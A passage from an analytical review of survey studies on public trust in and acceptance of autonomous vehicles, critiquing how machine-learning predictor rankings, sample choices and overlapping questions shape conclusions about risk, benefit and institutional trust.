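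The question about letting a teenager ride alone ranked sixth, and the team was surprised that the questions about younger children ranked lower. This may be because answers to those questions varied less. With 89% of participants refusing to let a child under 13 ride alone, the answers do little to distinguish people who trust AVs from people who don't, whereas answers to the teenager question split 70 to 30. The team also didn't specify whether the child was the participant's own, which could easily change the answer.

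According to Ayoub and colleagues, an earlier regression study by Raue and colleagues (2019) also found that perceived benefit and perceived risk, along with negative feelings about driving, were related to people's attitudes to AVs. Its model accounted for 72% of the variation in interest in using AVs, but a second model accounted for only 31% of the variation in parents' attitudes to letting children ride alone. Ayoub's team adapted many of its questions from this study, so the agreement between the two is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems.

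Ayoub and colleagues conclude that dispositional trust matters more than initial learned trust because the predictors they class as dispositional rank higher. This conclusion depends on classing perceived benefit and risk as dispositional, which is doubtful. If these beliefs count as learned, the two highest-ranked predictors are learned and the conclusion reverses.

### Does riding in an AV change the pattern?

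Perceived benefit and risk predicted trust less strongly among people who said they had been in an AV. Among participants who saw little benefit in AVs or rated the risk high, those who had been in one trusted AVs more than those who hadn't. The difference was reversed among participants who saw a lot of benefit or rated the risk low.

Ayoub and colleagues recommend that manufacturers let more people try AVs, especially people who see high risks or no benefits, because experience could increase their trust. The same reasoning would imply that a ride lowers the trust of enthusiasts, which they don't discuss in their advice. A ride could plausibly do both, by replacing vague hopes and fears with an impression of how the car drives. But the survey compares different people, and sceptics who chose to ride in an AV may already have been more trusting than other sceptics.

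Careless answers could also produce the whole pattern. If 200 of the 1,054 participants had clicked at random, about 100 of them would have claimed to have been in an AV. If the real rate was 5%, only about 43 of the other 854 would have truthfully said so. Most of the supposed riders would then have given trust ratings unrelated to their benefit and risk ratings, which would make the link between beliefs and trust look weaker in this group. The team screened out the most obvious cases, but given the 23% figure, the question about AV experience probably still didn't work well.

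The interaction is small. Summed over all participants, it comes to 22 for benefit and 42 for risk, or about 0.02 and 0.04 in log odds per person. For someone with an even chance of trusting AVs, this changes the probability by roughly one percentage point or less, or by up to two points if the sums include only half of the joint effect. Capturing strong interactions is one of the main advantages of tree models over logistic regression, so the absence of such interactions may explain why the two methods performed so similarly.

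In the model, high perceived risk also went with *more* trust among people who knew a lot about AVs and among people who were excited about driving. Of all participants, 28% rated both their knowledge and the risk as high, and 77.5% of this group considered AVs beneficial. The team suggests that knowledgeable people believe they can handle the risks or think the benefits outweigh them. Again, a habit of giving high ratings would produce much the same result.

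### Two individual predictions

Ayoub and colleagues also use SHAP to explain the predictions for two randomly selected participants. The model starts from its average output of 0.54, which corresponds to a 63% chance of trust if it is in log odds like the SHAP values. One participant rated the benefit of AVs at 6, their own knowledge at 7, and their excitement about driving and eagerness to adopt new technology at 6 each. They had been in an AV, would let a teenager ride alone in one, and had been driving for only four years. These answers all raised the prediction. Their risk rating for AVs, the highest possible at 7, lowered it, but the model still correctly predicted that they trusted AVs.

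The other participant had driven for 21 years and rated risk at 5, benefit and eagerness at 4, knowledge at 2, and excitement and fear at 1. The model correctly predicted that this participant would distrust AVs, even though they thought AVs were less risky than the trusting participant did. Risk is the second most important predictor on average, but a high risk rating doesn't determine whether an individual will trust AVs. We can't tell from two cases how common this is, but it fits with the large share of participants who thought AVs were both risky and beneficial.

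### Acceptance surveys in India and Bahrain

Acceptance surveys measure whether people would use AVs, which they might do without trusting them. In *Do two-wheeler riders propel towards autonomous driving?*, Datta, Sankeerthana and Kadali (2024) report a survey of 1,673 people in five districts of Telangana, India. Interviewers spoke to them in person between December 2021 and February 2022, and showed them videos of AVs because none operated on Indian roads. The interviewers asked whether they would take a free daily commute in a fully automated car or keep using their scooter or motorcycle. A random forest predicted this choice with an area under the ROC curve of 0.851.

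Attitude towards AVs ranked first among the psychological factors, followed by ease of use, acceptance, compatibility with AVs, usefulness and social norms. Perceived benefits and trust contributed less. The ranking is based on how much splitting on each factor reduced the mixing of the two groups in the forest's trees, not on SHAP values.

Several of the leading factors overlap with the choice they predict, which is whether to take a free ride in an AV. The acceptance questions, for example, measure how likely people are to use AVs for short and long trips, and one attitude statement is about buying an AV for daily use. Unsurprisingly, people who say they would use an AV also say they would take the free ride, but this does little to explain why.

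The published figures are also inconsistent. Datta and colleagues report that 1,287 people chose the AV and 1,386 chose their two-wheeler, which adds up to 1,000 more people than they surveyed. If the two-wheeler count is 1,000 too high, 77% chose the AV; if the AV count is, 17% did. Always guessing the more popular option would be right 77% of the time in the first case and 83% in the second, so the forest's reported accuracy of 85.1% could be an improvement of eight points or only two. Datta and colleagues also describe the coding of the two options in opposite ways, and some of their other statistical tests appear to use only about 674 people. The ranking is therefore weak evidence, even though reversing the codes would not change the order of the factors.

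Affinity for technology ranked first in Bahrain. *Determining Factors Affecting Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles* (Gazder and Algherbal, 2025) analysed an online survey of 465 residents from November 2021, about 79% of them under 35. All respondents received a definition of AVs and two explanatory videos. The study used a neural network, which passes weighted sums of the answers through a layer of five simple units, to predict how likely people were to switch to AVs for trips to work or education. On test data, the predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual answers.

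The researchers ranked the predictors by how much of the weight in the network came from each one. Being tech-savvy scored 0.76 and "comparison with traditional vehicles" scored 0.74, followed by weekly driving hours, education and age. The comparison score combines three statements, including that AVs will be easier to drive than ordinary cars, so it largely measures people's opinion of AVs. The tech-savvy score includes wanting to be the first among one's acquaintances to buy a driverless vehicle. Someone who agrees with that statement is likely to switch to an AV whether or not they care about other gadgets.

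Gazder and Algherbal also removed the predictors one at a time and found nearly the same error whichever one they removed. They dismissed this test as uninformative and relied on the weights, but it suggests that no single predictor contributed much to the network's accuracy. Either the predictors overlap heavily or most of them add little, and in both cases their exact order deserves little confidence.

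### Safety beliefs and approval of AV testing

*Applying Machine Learning to Explore Feelings about Sharing the Road* (Asadi-Shekari, Saadi and Cools, 2022) examines how people outside the car view AVs, using 795 answers to a 2019 survey by Bike Pittsburgh, a group that campaigns for cyclists. Just over 47% of respondents fully approved of companies testing AVs on public streets, and the paper trained models to predict which respondents did. It used SHAP to drop weak predictors one by one. XGBoost reached 80% accuracy with only four predictors, and a random forest with four reached 76%, compared with about 53% for always guessing the larger group.

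They then built a single decision tree from the same four questions, which makes the model easy to follow:

1. People who thought AVs would make traffic injuries and deaths significantly better were likely to approve.
2. Of the rest, those who had changed their opinion after the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018, were unlikely to approve.
3. If the crash had not changed their opinion, those who opposed a speed limit of 25 miles per hour for AVs were likely to approve.
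4. Those who supported the limit were likely to approve only if they thought it was very safe to share the road with AVs.

The tree was right about 79% of the time, although no respondents were set aside to test it. All four questions concern safety, and the leading one is about a specific benefit, fewer injuries and deaths. Benefit and risk were also important in the survey by Ayoub and colleagues. But the tree was built from the answers of people in touch with a cycling group, who had reason to care about being hit by a car, and the group wrote the questions. Its survey measured neither trust nor willingness to ride.

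### Understanding of driver assistance

Musau, Gyimah and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Factors Influencing Driver Willingness to Accept Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, surveyed 1,000 American drivers about features such as lane keeping. Trust in the technology ranked first by SHAP value among the predictors of willingness to accept these features. Income, the price of the car, willingness to pay for the features and having none of them in one's car also ranked high. Age and gender had less influence.

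The model predicted whether drivers said they clearly understood what the features do. It found that people who trust driver assistance are more likely to say they understand it. Despite the paper's title, the model did not predict willingness to accept the technology, so the paper's statements about adoption go beyond the data.

The model also predicted this outcome poorly. The software trained many models automatically, and the best was right for 78% of the people in the test data. But the reported figures imply that about three-quarters of drivers answered "yes", so a model that always guessed "yes" would be almost as accurate. The paper reports that the model identified 98% of the "yes" answers but only 14% of the "no" answers. The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, is 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. A SHAP ranking explains a model's predictions, and this model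 rarely recognised drivers who didn't understand the features.

It is also unclear which model the ranking describes. The study used a version of SHAP designed for tree models, but its best single model was a neural network, and its best combined model gave a neural network 87.5% of the weight.

### Larger surveys without machine learning

Surveys that use conventional statistics can help show whether the machine-learning results are typical. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Saravanos, 2026) covers 18,603 people in 17 countries on five continents and concerns Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in certain conditions but need a human ready to take over. The main predictors of intention to use them were performance expectancy (how useful people expect the car to be), social influence (what people around them think) and hedonic motivation (how enjoyable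 they expect it to be). Age, gender and experience with driver assistance were weaker predictors.

Expected usefulness is close to what Ayoub and colleagues called benefit, so the importance of benefit is not limited to American online workers. Saravanos's results also point to a factor missing from the American survey, social influence. Ayoub's team did not ask what participants' friends and families thought of AVs, so it could not rank that factor.

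Perceived benefit was less prominent in a South Korean survey of 2,000 people from July 2019. Using regression, Park, Kim and Moon (2025), in *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?*, name knowledge, perceived risk, the image of the technology and "conditional value" as influences on acceptance of AVs. Conditional value reflects how people's attitude changes when they imagine being a taxi driver, whose job a driverless car might take. The relationship between perceived benefit and acceptance depended on conditional value.

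The wording of the questions may partly explain the difference from the American results. Park and colleagues set out to measure the perceived risks and benefits of AI-based robot technologies in general. A person can think robots are useful in factories and hospitals and still see no point in a driverless car, so questions about robots in general should predict acceptance of AVs less well than questions about AVs.

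### How the rankings compare

| Survey | Sample | Outcome | Method | Top predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayoub and colleagues | 1,054 US online workers | Trust in AVs | XGBoost, SHAP | Benefit, risk, excitement about driving |
| Datta and colleagues | 1,673 people in Telangana, India | Choosing a free AV ride (acceptance) | Random forest | Attitude, ease of use, acceptance |
| Gazder and Algherbal | 465 residents of Bahrain | Likelihood of switching to AVs (acceptance) | Neural network | Being tech-savvy, comparison with ordinary cars |
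| Asadi-Shekari and colleagues | 795 people reached by a Pittsburgh cycling group | Approval of AV testing on public streets | XGBoost, SHAP | Effect on injuries and deaths, safety of sharing the road |
| Musau and colleagues | 1,000 US drivers | Understanding of driver assistance | Automated model selection, SHAP | Trust, not having the features |
| Saravanos | 18,603 people in 17 countries | Intention to use Level 3 cars (acceptance) | Conventional acceptance model | Usefulness, social influence, enjoyment |
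| Park and colleagues | 2,000 South Koreans | Acceptance of AVs | Regression | Knowledge, image, conditional value and risk (not ranked) |

Of the seven surveys in this table, only the one by Ayoub and colleagues has trust as its outcome, although Kaufman and colleagues' later survey of young adults also measured trust. In most of the other six, opinions about the technology predict people's answers better than their age, gender or education do. This pattern holds across countries and methods, but the questions make it likely, because opinions about AVs are naturally more closely related to each other than to demographic traits.

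Where researchers used trust as a predictor, its rank varied widely. It came first in the driver-assistance survey, outside the top five in Bahrain and low in the Indian random forest. Yet Datta and colleagues found trust among the main influences on adoption when they analysed the Indian answers with structural equation models, which are sets of linked regressions whose paths researchers specify in advance. The results may differ because trust shapes people's general attitude to AVs. A structural equation model can include the effect trust has through attitude, while adding the trust score to a random forest that already uses the attitude score may improve its predictions little.

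Trust's low rank in some of these surveys is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't matter for acceptance. The same caution applies to the predictors of trust. Perceived benefit and risk ranked highest in one survey, but they were the only two questions that asked directly for an opinion of AVs, and the survey didn't ask about personality or the companies that make the cars.

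## Which factors predict trust among young adults?

In the survey by Kaufman and colleagues, young adults' overall view of the risks and benefits of AVs was the best predictor of their trust. The next best predictors were whether they expected AVs to reduce accidents and whether they thought an AV would be easy to use. The survey asked about nine possible benefits, nine possible risks, and many subjects that Ayoub and colleagues had left out, such as personality and trust in the companies behind the cars. It can therefore show which benefits and risks matter most, and whether opinions about risk and benefit still predict trust best when compared with many more factors.

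### The sample

The study had 1,457 participants, 73.9% of them female. People aged 18 to 35 were eligible, but the mean age was 20.7 and about 78% were 18 to 21. The team recruited them through email lists and a pool of undergraduates who earn course credit for taking part in studies. The survey took a median of 18 minutes. The final sample included only people who passed three attention checks, and excluded those who finished unrealistically fast or gave the same pattern of answers throughout.

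Kaufman and colleagues don't say when they ran the survey, but a version of their paper appeared in September 2024, so the answers are more than two years old. Robotaxis have become more common since then, so a similar sample today would probably include more people who have ridden in one.

The team chose a single age group for two reasons. First, young adults tend to be comfortable with new technology and may adopt AVs early, so their concerns are worth knowing. Second, age often predicts trust in surveys of the general public, but it may do so only because younger people know more about technology or are more open to it. If everyone is about the same age, age can't stand in for these differences, and the model has to include them directly.

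Without older participants, the study can't show whether those differences explain the age gap in the wider public. It's also unclear whether its findings are specific to young adults, because opinions about benefit and risk also ranked highest among Ayoub and colleagues' online workers of all ages. The extra detail in the newer study seems to come from asking more questions.

### What counted as trust

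Participants first read that AVs "drive without the need for human intervention" and saw a cartoon of a driverless car in ordinary traffic. This should have made them less likely to confuse AVs with driver assistance. The description also said that AVs bring passengers to their destination "safely", shortly before participants were asked whether AVs are safe. That wording may have raised trust slightly overall, but since everyone read it, it probably explains few of the differences between participants.

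The trust score combines ten statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- AVs are more dependable than human drivers.
- AVs will adapt well to new environments.
- The goals for AVs match my own.
- Using an AV would be dangerous to me (reversed).
- AVs would be dangerous to other drivers and pedestrians (reversed).
- I would feel safe while using an AV.
- I would trust an AV.
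- Using an AV would be a good idea.
- Overall, I feel positive about AVs.
- I will recommend riding in AVs to family and friends.

Using ten statements reduces noise in the score but broadens what it measures. The last three statements are closer to approval or acceptance than to trust, and several of the ten resemble questions the team used as predictors.

The team split people at the midpoint of the possible range of scores, so "high trust" includes anyone whose answers were slightly favourable on balance.

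### The predictors

Most of the questions came from established questionnaires. About ten people tried out the survey beforehand so that the team could fix anything confusing.

| Subject | Examples of what the survey asked |
|---|---|
| Driving | Driving style (43 statements), how often people drive, collisions in the past three years, anxious thoughts at the wheel |
| Technology | Knowledge of AVs, use of driver assistance, confidence with technology, speed of adopting it, past rides in an AV |
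| Background | Age, gender, education, household income, political leaning |
| Psychology | Personality, cultural values, self-esteem, willingness to take risks, desire for control, tolerance of ambiguity |
| Institutions | Trust in technology companies, carmakers and government |
| General views of AVs | Whether AVs are feasible, whether they make decisions as humans do |
| Benefits | Fewer accidents, less traffic, lower emissions, better fuel economy, cheaper transport, mobility for people who can't drive, free time, fun, faster trips |
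| Risks | System failure, legal liability, hacking, data privacy, poor performance in varied weather and terrain, cost, losing control, not understanding the car's decisions, difficulty of use |
| Overall judgement | The trade-off between risk and benefit, from 1 (all risk, no benefit) to 7 (no risk, all benefit) |

The question about past rides was better than the yes-or-no version in Ayoub and colleagues' survey because it had separate answers for fully and partially automated vehicles, so someone who had only been in a car with lane keeping could answer accurately.

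On the overall question, however, a person who sees great benefits and great risks, as many of Ayoub and colleagues' participants did, might choose 4, and so might someone who sees little of either. The questions on individual risks and benefits can distinguish these two people, which is one reason those questions might add something to the model.

### How well the models predicted trust

The team compared seven models. The radial support vector machine in this table works like the linear one but can draw a curved boundary between the groups.

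| Model | Balanced accuracy | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 85.8% | 0.934 |
| Logistic regression | 84.0% | 0.922 |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 0.922 |
| Radial support vector machine | 83.8% | 0.888 |
| XGBoost | 82.5% | 0.906 |
| Decision tree | 80.0% | 0.800 |
| Naïve Bayes | 79.7% | 0.875 |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 0.500 |

The random forest classified about six in seven people correctly. It beat logistic regression by 1.8 percentage points, or roughly 26 people, but each model's score varied by about two points between the five test groups. XGBoost did worse than logistic regression in this survey, although it came first in Ayoub and colleagues' comparison. So neither survey gives much reason to prefer one of these methods over another.

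The models may also have scored so similarly because Kaufman and colleagues gave them weighted combinations of the answers rather than the individual answers. Combining the answers beforehand makes it harder for a tree model to detect when one answer matters only alongside another, and the team used machine learning partly to find such patterns.

The reported accuracy may be slightly too high, because the team seems to have selected the 130 predictors using everyone's trust scores, including those of the people it later tested the models on. But 85.8% is so far above 50% that this can't change the basic result that the answers predict trust well.

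### The twenty leading factors

Kaufman and colleagues used SHAP to rank the predictors in the random forest. Twelve of the top 20 concern risks and benefits:

| Group | Factors, with rank |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | Trade-off between risk and benefit (1) |
| Benefits | Fewer accidents (2), more fun (4), faster trips (12), less traffic (15), better fuel economy (18) |
| Risks | Ease of use (3), losing control (5), not understanding the car's decisions (6), system failures (9), performance in varied conditions (16), hacking (19) |
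| Institutional trust | Technology companies (8), carmakers (10 or 11), government authorities (14) |
| Other views and knowledge of AVs | Feasibility (7), belief that AVs decide as humans do (10 or 11), knowing what AVs are for (13) |
| Technology and experience | Being quick to adopt new technology (17), having ridden in an AV (20) |

The paper ranks both trust in carmakers and the belief about human-like decisions 10th, and ranks nothing 11th. One of them is presumably 11th, but which one is unimportant.

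Kaufman and colleagues classify ease of use as a risk, but participants rated whether they would find an AV easy to use, and agreement was associated with more trust. If ease of use is counted as a benefit, benefits rank second, third and fourth, and the highest-ranked risk, losing control, is fifth. This fits Ayoub and colleagues' finding that benefit mattered more than risk, but fits less well with Kaufman and colleagues' emphasis on usability as a risk.

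Most of the highest-ranked hopes and worries were about the ride itself: whether the car will crash, whether it will be easy and fun to use, and how it will feel to hand over control to something whose decisions are hard to follow. The questions outside the top 20 were more often about money, law or society, including the cost of AVs, legal liability, data privacy, emissions, and mobility for people who can't drive. Someone can believe that AVs would help blind people get around without wanting to ride in one.

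The survey also didn't ask about at least one common worry, job losses. HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust Driverless Cars. Here's Why* (2026) reports on a separate study of 4,631 US adults, surveyed in late 2021, in which about 85% expected driverless cars to cause job losses. UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* quotes Behram Wali, an urban planning researcher at the university, who argues that many people judge AVs by who gains and who loses as well as by whether the cars work. Fear of job losses could lower agreement that using an AV is a good idea, which is part of the trust score, even if it doesn't make people doubt the car's driving. It might therefore have ranked among the predictors if the survey had included it.

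### Comparing the two groups one question at a time

The team also compared the high-trust and low-trust groups on each question with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the answers and checks whether one group's tend to be higher. With a sample this large, nearly every difference was statistically significant, including many too small to matter. The size of each difference is more informative, and the team reports it as Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of answers within the groups. For the overall judgement, the gap is 4.63 − 3.23 = 1.40 and the spread is about 0.84, so d = 1.66.

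In this table, the overall judgement runs from 1 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 5.

| Question | Low-trust average | High-trust average | d | Order by d | SHAP rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk-benefit judgement | 3.23 | 4.63 | 1.66 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of use | 2.55 | 3.72 | 1.14 | 2 | 3 |
| Fewer accidents | 2.79 | 3.89 | 1.12 | 3 | 2 |
| Trust in technology companies | 2.19 | 3.09 | 0.91 | 4 | 8 |
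| More fun | 2.38 | 3.46 | 0.91 | 5 | 4 |
| Feasibility | 2.58 | 3.43 | 0.88 | 6 | 7 |
| Faster trips | 2.46 | 3.36 | 0.86 | 7 | 12 |
| Less traffic | 2.82 | 3.71 | 0.80 | 8 | 15 |
| Trust in carmakers | 2.47 | 3.28 | 0.79 | 9 | 10 or 11 |
| AVs decide as humans do | 1.70 | 2.42 | 0.76 | 10 | 10 or 11 |
| Losing control | 4.18 | 3.37 | −0.74 | 11 | 5 |
| Lower emissions | 3.02 | 3.76 | 0.69 | 12 | Outside top 20 |

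A d of 0.8 or more is conventionally considered large, and the first eight differences meet that threshold. The difference in overall judgement is much larger than the others. If the answers in each group are roughly bell-shaped, labelling everyone who answered 4 or more on this question "high trust" would correctly classify roughly 92% of the high-trust group and 62% of the low-trust group. This one question would therefore give a balanced accuracy of about 77%, compared with 85.8% from 130 predictors.

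The two orderings agree at the top but differ further down. Worry about losing control rises from 11th place by d to 5th by SHAP, and worry about not understanding the car's decisions rises from 17th to 6th, while the expected benefits of less traffic and faster trips fall. The benefit questions probably overlap a good deal, since a person who expects AVs to ease traffic will usually expect faster trips as well. Once a model includes one of these answers, adding another improves it little. Worries about control and understanding may add information that the benefit questions don't provide. Lower emissions may have dropped out of the top 20 because it overlaps with fuel economy.

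The averages also show that the high-trust group was lukewarm. It leaned only slightly towards benefit on the overall question, was neutral about technology companies, and was still somewhat worried about losing control. Even this group averaged 2.42, on the side of disagreement, for the belief that AVs make decisions as humans do. Kaufman and colleagues correctly write that people who saw AV decisions as more human-like trusted AVs more, but most of the high-trust group can't have held that belief with any conviction. They mainly rejected it less firmly than the others did.

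### Removing the risk and benefit questions

The team's two ablations show how much of the accuracy depends on the risk and benefit questions.

| Predictors | Balanced accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All 130 | 85.8% | – |
| Risk and benefit questions only | 84.6% | 1.2 points |
| Everything except risk and benefit questions | 73.8% | 12.0 points |

The survey had 18 questions on specific risks and benefits and one asking for an overall judgement, so the model with only these questions used at most 19 predictors. It scored 1.2 points lower than the full model. This difference is smaller than the variation between test groups, so the other 111 or more predictors may have added nothing once the model had the risk and benefit answers. The top five predictors were the same in both models: the overall judgement, ease of use, fewer accidents, more fun and losing control.

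Without the risk and benefit questions, accuracy fell by 12 points to 73.8%, a drop far too large to be due to chance. That accuracy is still much better than guessing, but slightly below the roughly 77% that the overall question alone could probably achieve.

In the model without those questions, the five strongest predictors were trust in technology companies, trust in carmakers, feasibility, knowing what AVs are for, and trust in government authorities. Personality and driving style contributed little to any of the models. Feasibility and knowing what AVs are for also seem closer to opinions and knowledge of the technology than to lasting traits. A model that used only facts about the person, such as age, temperament and habits, would presumably do worse than 73.8%.

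In the two ablations, institutional trust and the other remaining predictors raise accuracy from 50% to 73.8% when used alone, but by only 1.2 points when added to the risk and benefit answers. So the risk and benefit answers already contain nearly all the information these predictors provide about a person's trust in AVs.

Institutional trust may still matter. If trusting technology companies led people to expect fewer crashes, and that expectation led them to trust AVs, institutional trust would be an important cause even though it would add little to a model that already included crash expectations. The ablation results would also look much the same if general enthusiasm for technology influenced all of these answers.

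### Trust in institutions

All three questions on institutional trust ranked among the top 20 predictors, and Kaufman and colleagues offer two explanations. People may recognise that AVs will work well only if the organisations that build and regulate them do. Or some people may trust more easily than others, whether they are judging a company, a ministry or a car.

The order of the three institutions slightly favours the first explanation. In both the full model and the one without risk and benefit questions, trust in technology companies was the strongest predictor, followed by trust in carmakers and then in government. A general readiness to trust should have made the three about equally useful as predictors, whereas an AV's performance depends most directly on whoever writes its software, which would explain why technology companies ranked first. The evidence is weak because each institution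 had only one question. The team also acknowledges that "technology companies" is a broad label, and that a participant's answer could reflect a view of one company or of something it did in the past.

### Why past rides ranked only twentieth

People who had ridden in an AV were more likely to trust AVs, but riding experience was only the 20th most important factor. Kaufman and colleagues say this finding matters for companies such as Waymo, which they describe as often claiming that people will trust AVs once they have tried them. They argue that researchers and designers should give priority to other factors.

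The ranking doesn't really support this advice. Few students are likely to have ridden in a fully driverless car by 2024, and a factor that affects few people gets a low average SHAP value. Riding in one could therefore rank 20th even if it greatly changed the views of those who had done it.

A ride may also change trust by changing beliefs. After a smooth robotaxi trip, someone may come to think that AVs are easy to use (ranked 3rd in the model) and unlikely to crash (ranked 2nd). Much of the ride's importance would then be attributed to those two beliefs. Consistent with this, the team lists experience among the most important factors in the model without risk and benefit questions.

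### What the researchers advise designers to do

Kaufman and colleagues give a good deal of design advice, none of which their survey tested. They acknowledge that designers will have to build and test the features to find out whether the advice is sound. All of the advice assumes that changing a belief would change trust. For example, they write that addressing the most important risks and benefits through design "can drastically impact" people's trust, but a survey taken at one moment can't establish that.

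The paper's first recommendation is that AVs explain what they are doing and why, in real time and in terms that riders of any background can follow. In the survey, worries about control and about not understanding the car were among the better predictors of trust, but this doesn't establish whether explanations relieve those worries. A rider who learns that the car is braking for a pedestrian may feel reassured, or may wonder what would have happened if the car had not detected the pedestrian.

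They also suggest displays that show the car working properly and within its limits. These displays should be realistic, because playing down errors could lead people to rely on the car too much. The aim is then calibrated trust, which the survey didn't measure. It recorded how much people trusted AVs but had no standard for how much they should trust them.

The team recommends using education campaigns and messages during the ride to tell people about benefits such as fewer crashes, less traffic, faster trips and more fun. It also proposes showing riders their fuel savings or the reduction in emissions. The case for this is weak even by the team's own ranking, in which fuel economy came 18th and emissions missed the top 20.

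Kaufman and colleagues also conclude that benefits must go beyond what human driving can offer, because all five specific benefits in the top 20 do. But nearly all the benefits in the survey were improvements on present-day transport, such as fewer crashes or lower costs. The ranking therefore can't show that people care more about improvements than about, say, a ride just as good as a taxi.

The researchers advise making the car's communication more human-like, but they also warn that people may expect a very human-seeming car to have human biases and make human mistakes, because people often treat computers as they would treat other people. The survey gives only modest support for the advice, since participants in both groups tended to disagree that AVs decide as humans do.

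Another proposal is to tailor the car's messages to each rider's "trait profile", possibly automatically. But personality was one of the weaker predictors in the survey and contributed very little to the model. The results suggest asking riders what worries them instead, which would be simpler and would use one of the stronger predictors.

*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (Kaufman, 2025), a dissertation that reprints the study, adds that AVs should adapt their behaviour and communication to the driving situation. One piece of evidence is the concern about varied weather and terrain, which ranked 16th. But that concern is about whether the car can handle those conditions, and a rider who doubts that an AV can drive in snow may want it to drive better in snow more than to communicate differently.

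The researchers advise policymakers to set clear testing standards, certification procedures and rules on data sharing that the public can understand. They also want companies to publish independent safety evaluations and known limitations, such as poor performance in bad weather, and they warn against using findings like theirs to market AVs without matching investment in safety. This part of the advice depends least on the ranking, because accurate safety information would help people judge AVs correctly even if it lowered their trust, as it probably would for a car with a poor safety record.

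## How much of the ranking comes from the way the questions were asked and analysed?

Opinions about the risks and benefits of AVs were the best predictors of trust in both American trust surveys. The flaws in both analyses are too small to explain that result. The questions are a bigger problem, because some of the leading predictors nearly repeat the trust questions, and people gave all their answers in one sitting on similar rating scales. This probably makes opinions about risk and benefit look more important than they are, and may also make benefit look more important than risk.

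### Predictors that nearly repeat the trust questions

Kaufman and colleagues built their trust score from ten statements and predicted it from people's other answers. Several of the predictors cover almost the same ground as the statements in the score:

| Statement in the trust score | Similar predictor | SHAP rank of the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Using an AV would be dangerous to me; using an AV would be a good idea | Overall trade-off between the risks and benefits of using an AV | 1 |
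| AVs would be dangerous to other drivers and pedestrians | AVs can reduce crashes | 2 |
| I would feel safe while using an AV | I worry about giving up control to an AV | 5 |
| AVs are more dependable than human drivers | I worry about equipment and system failures | 9 |
| AVs will adapt well to new environments | I worry that AVs can't handle varied weather and terrain | 16 |

A person who considers AVs dangerous and a bad idea can hardly choose "no risk, all benefit" on the overall question. That question therefore predicts trust partly because the answers overlap in meaning, and that overlap tells us little about why people trust AVs.

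The model's accuracy also suggests a lot of overlap. Suppose the trust score is bell-shaped and has a reliability of 0.9. If people answered the ten statements twice, and a researcher split the scores at the middle each time, the share of people landing in the same group both times would be 1/2 + arcsin(0.9)/π, or about 86%. The random forest put 85.8% of people in the right group. On these assumptions, the other answers predicted a person's trust group about as well as asking the trust questions again would have. (With a reliability of 0.95, asking again would do better, at about 90%.)

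But overlap can't fully explain the ranking. Ayoub and colleagues measured trust with one question that doesn't mention danger, safety or good ideas, and benefit and risk still came first. In the survey of young adults, ease of use and fun ranked third and fourth, and neither repeats a statement in the trust score.

Kaufman and colleagues defend their score by arguing that people are bad at putting complex judgements such as trust into words, so ten statements should capture trust better than one. They also point to their large sample and use of validated questionnaires. But ten statements create more opportunities for overlap, and a large sample doesn't help because the overlap affects every respondent.

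The point about validation is weaker than it sounds. The team adapted the risk, benefit and trust statements from the same five sources, so their resemblance is unsurprising. Even a well-tested trust scale may not measure anything separate from perceived risk. The team could easily check this by rerunning the model with only "I would trust an autonomous vehicle" as the outcome, which is already one of the ten statements. The overall judgement would probably still rank near the top.

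### Answering style

Common-method bias is distortion caused by measuring different things in the same way. According to *Methodological Threat or Myth?*, a review of the evidence in personnel research, the usual concern is surveys in which the same people supply all the data. A tendency to agree with statements, or a good mood that day, affects a person's answers to different questions, so the answers are correlated for reasons unrelated to the subject. Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024), in *Common Method Bias*, call the problem widespread and hard to fix.

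Spector, Rosen and colleagues (2019) argue in *A New Perspective on Method Variance* that several sources of method variance affect each measure, so a shared method does not simply inflate correlations, as many researchers assume. In the trust surveys, a habit of giving high ratings would strengthen the link between benefit and trust, because it raises both. But it would weaken the link between risk and trust, because people who rate one high normally rate the other low.

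A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let r be the real strength of both links (positive for benefit, negative for risk), and let m be the share of variation in each answer that comes from rating style. The observed correlations are then:

benefit and trust: (1 − m)r + m

risk and trust: −(1 − m)r + m

Ayoub and colleagues observed 0.61 for benefit and −0.37 for risk. These equations give those figures if m is 0.12 and r is about 0.56, so rating style would need to account for only 12% of the variation to make two equally strong links look this different. That share isn't extreme, given that in *From Willingness to Practice*, a survey of primary-school teachers, a statistical model attributed about 30% of the variation in the average answer to the shared method. The calculation makes the lead of benefit over risk much less convincing, though it doesn't establish that the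 two matter equally.

People's tendency to rate everything high may also help explain why risk ranked second by SHAP value even though its correlation with trust was weaker than that of knowledge (0.41) or eagerness to adopt technology (0.42). A model that includes a person's other ratings can partly adjust for this tendency, which makes their risk rating more informative.

The survey of young adults has a similar pattern. People with high trust were more likely to agree that AVs can reduce transport costs (d = 0.66), but the two groups were equally worried that AVs will be too expensive (d = 0.00). Real opinions could explain some of this, since the price of a car differs from the cost of transport, but a tendency to agree with statements would produce the same pattern. Eight of the ten trust statements are favourable to AVs, so a person who strongly agreed with all ten would score 4.2 out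 of 5 and count as "high trust". The team's checks for careless answers would probably have missed a mild tendency to agree.

*Acceptance of conditionally automated cars* (de Winter and Nordhoff, 2022) provides better evidence on answering style. It analysed 41 statements about Level 3 cars, rated by 18,590 people in 17 countries, apparently in the same survey that Saravanos later used. A single factor, a weighted average of all the answers, accounted for 55% of the variation, and no other factor accounted for more than 4%. The main factor accounted for 60.0% of the variation among people who finished in under ten minutes and 48.6% among those who took more than twenty. Hurried agreement therefore seems to explain some of this factor, but most of it remains among people who took longer.

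### Why do the other predictors add so little?

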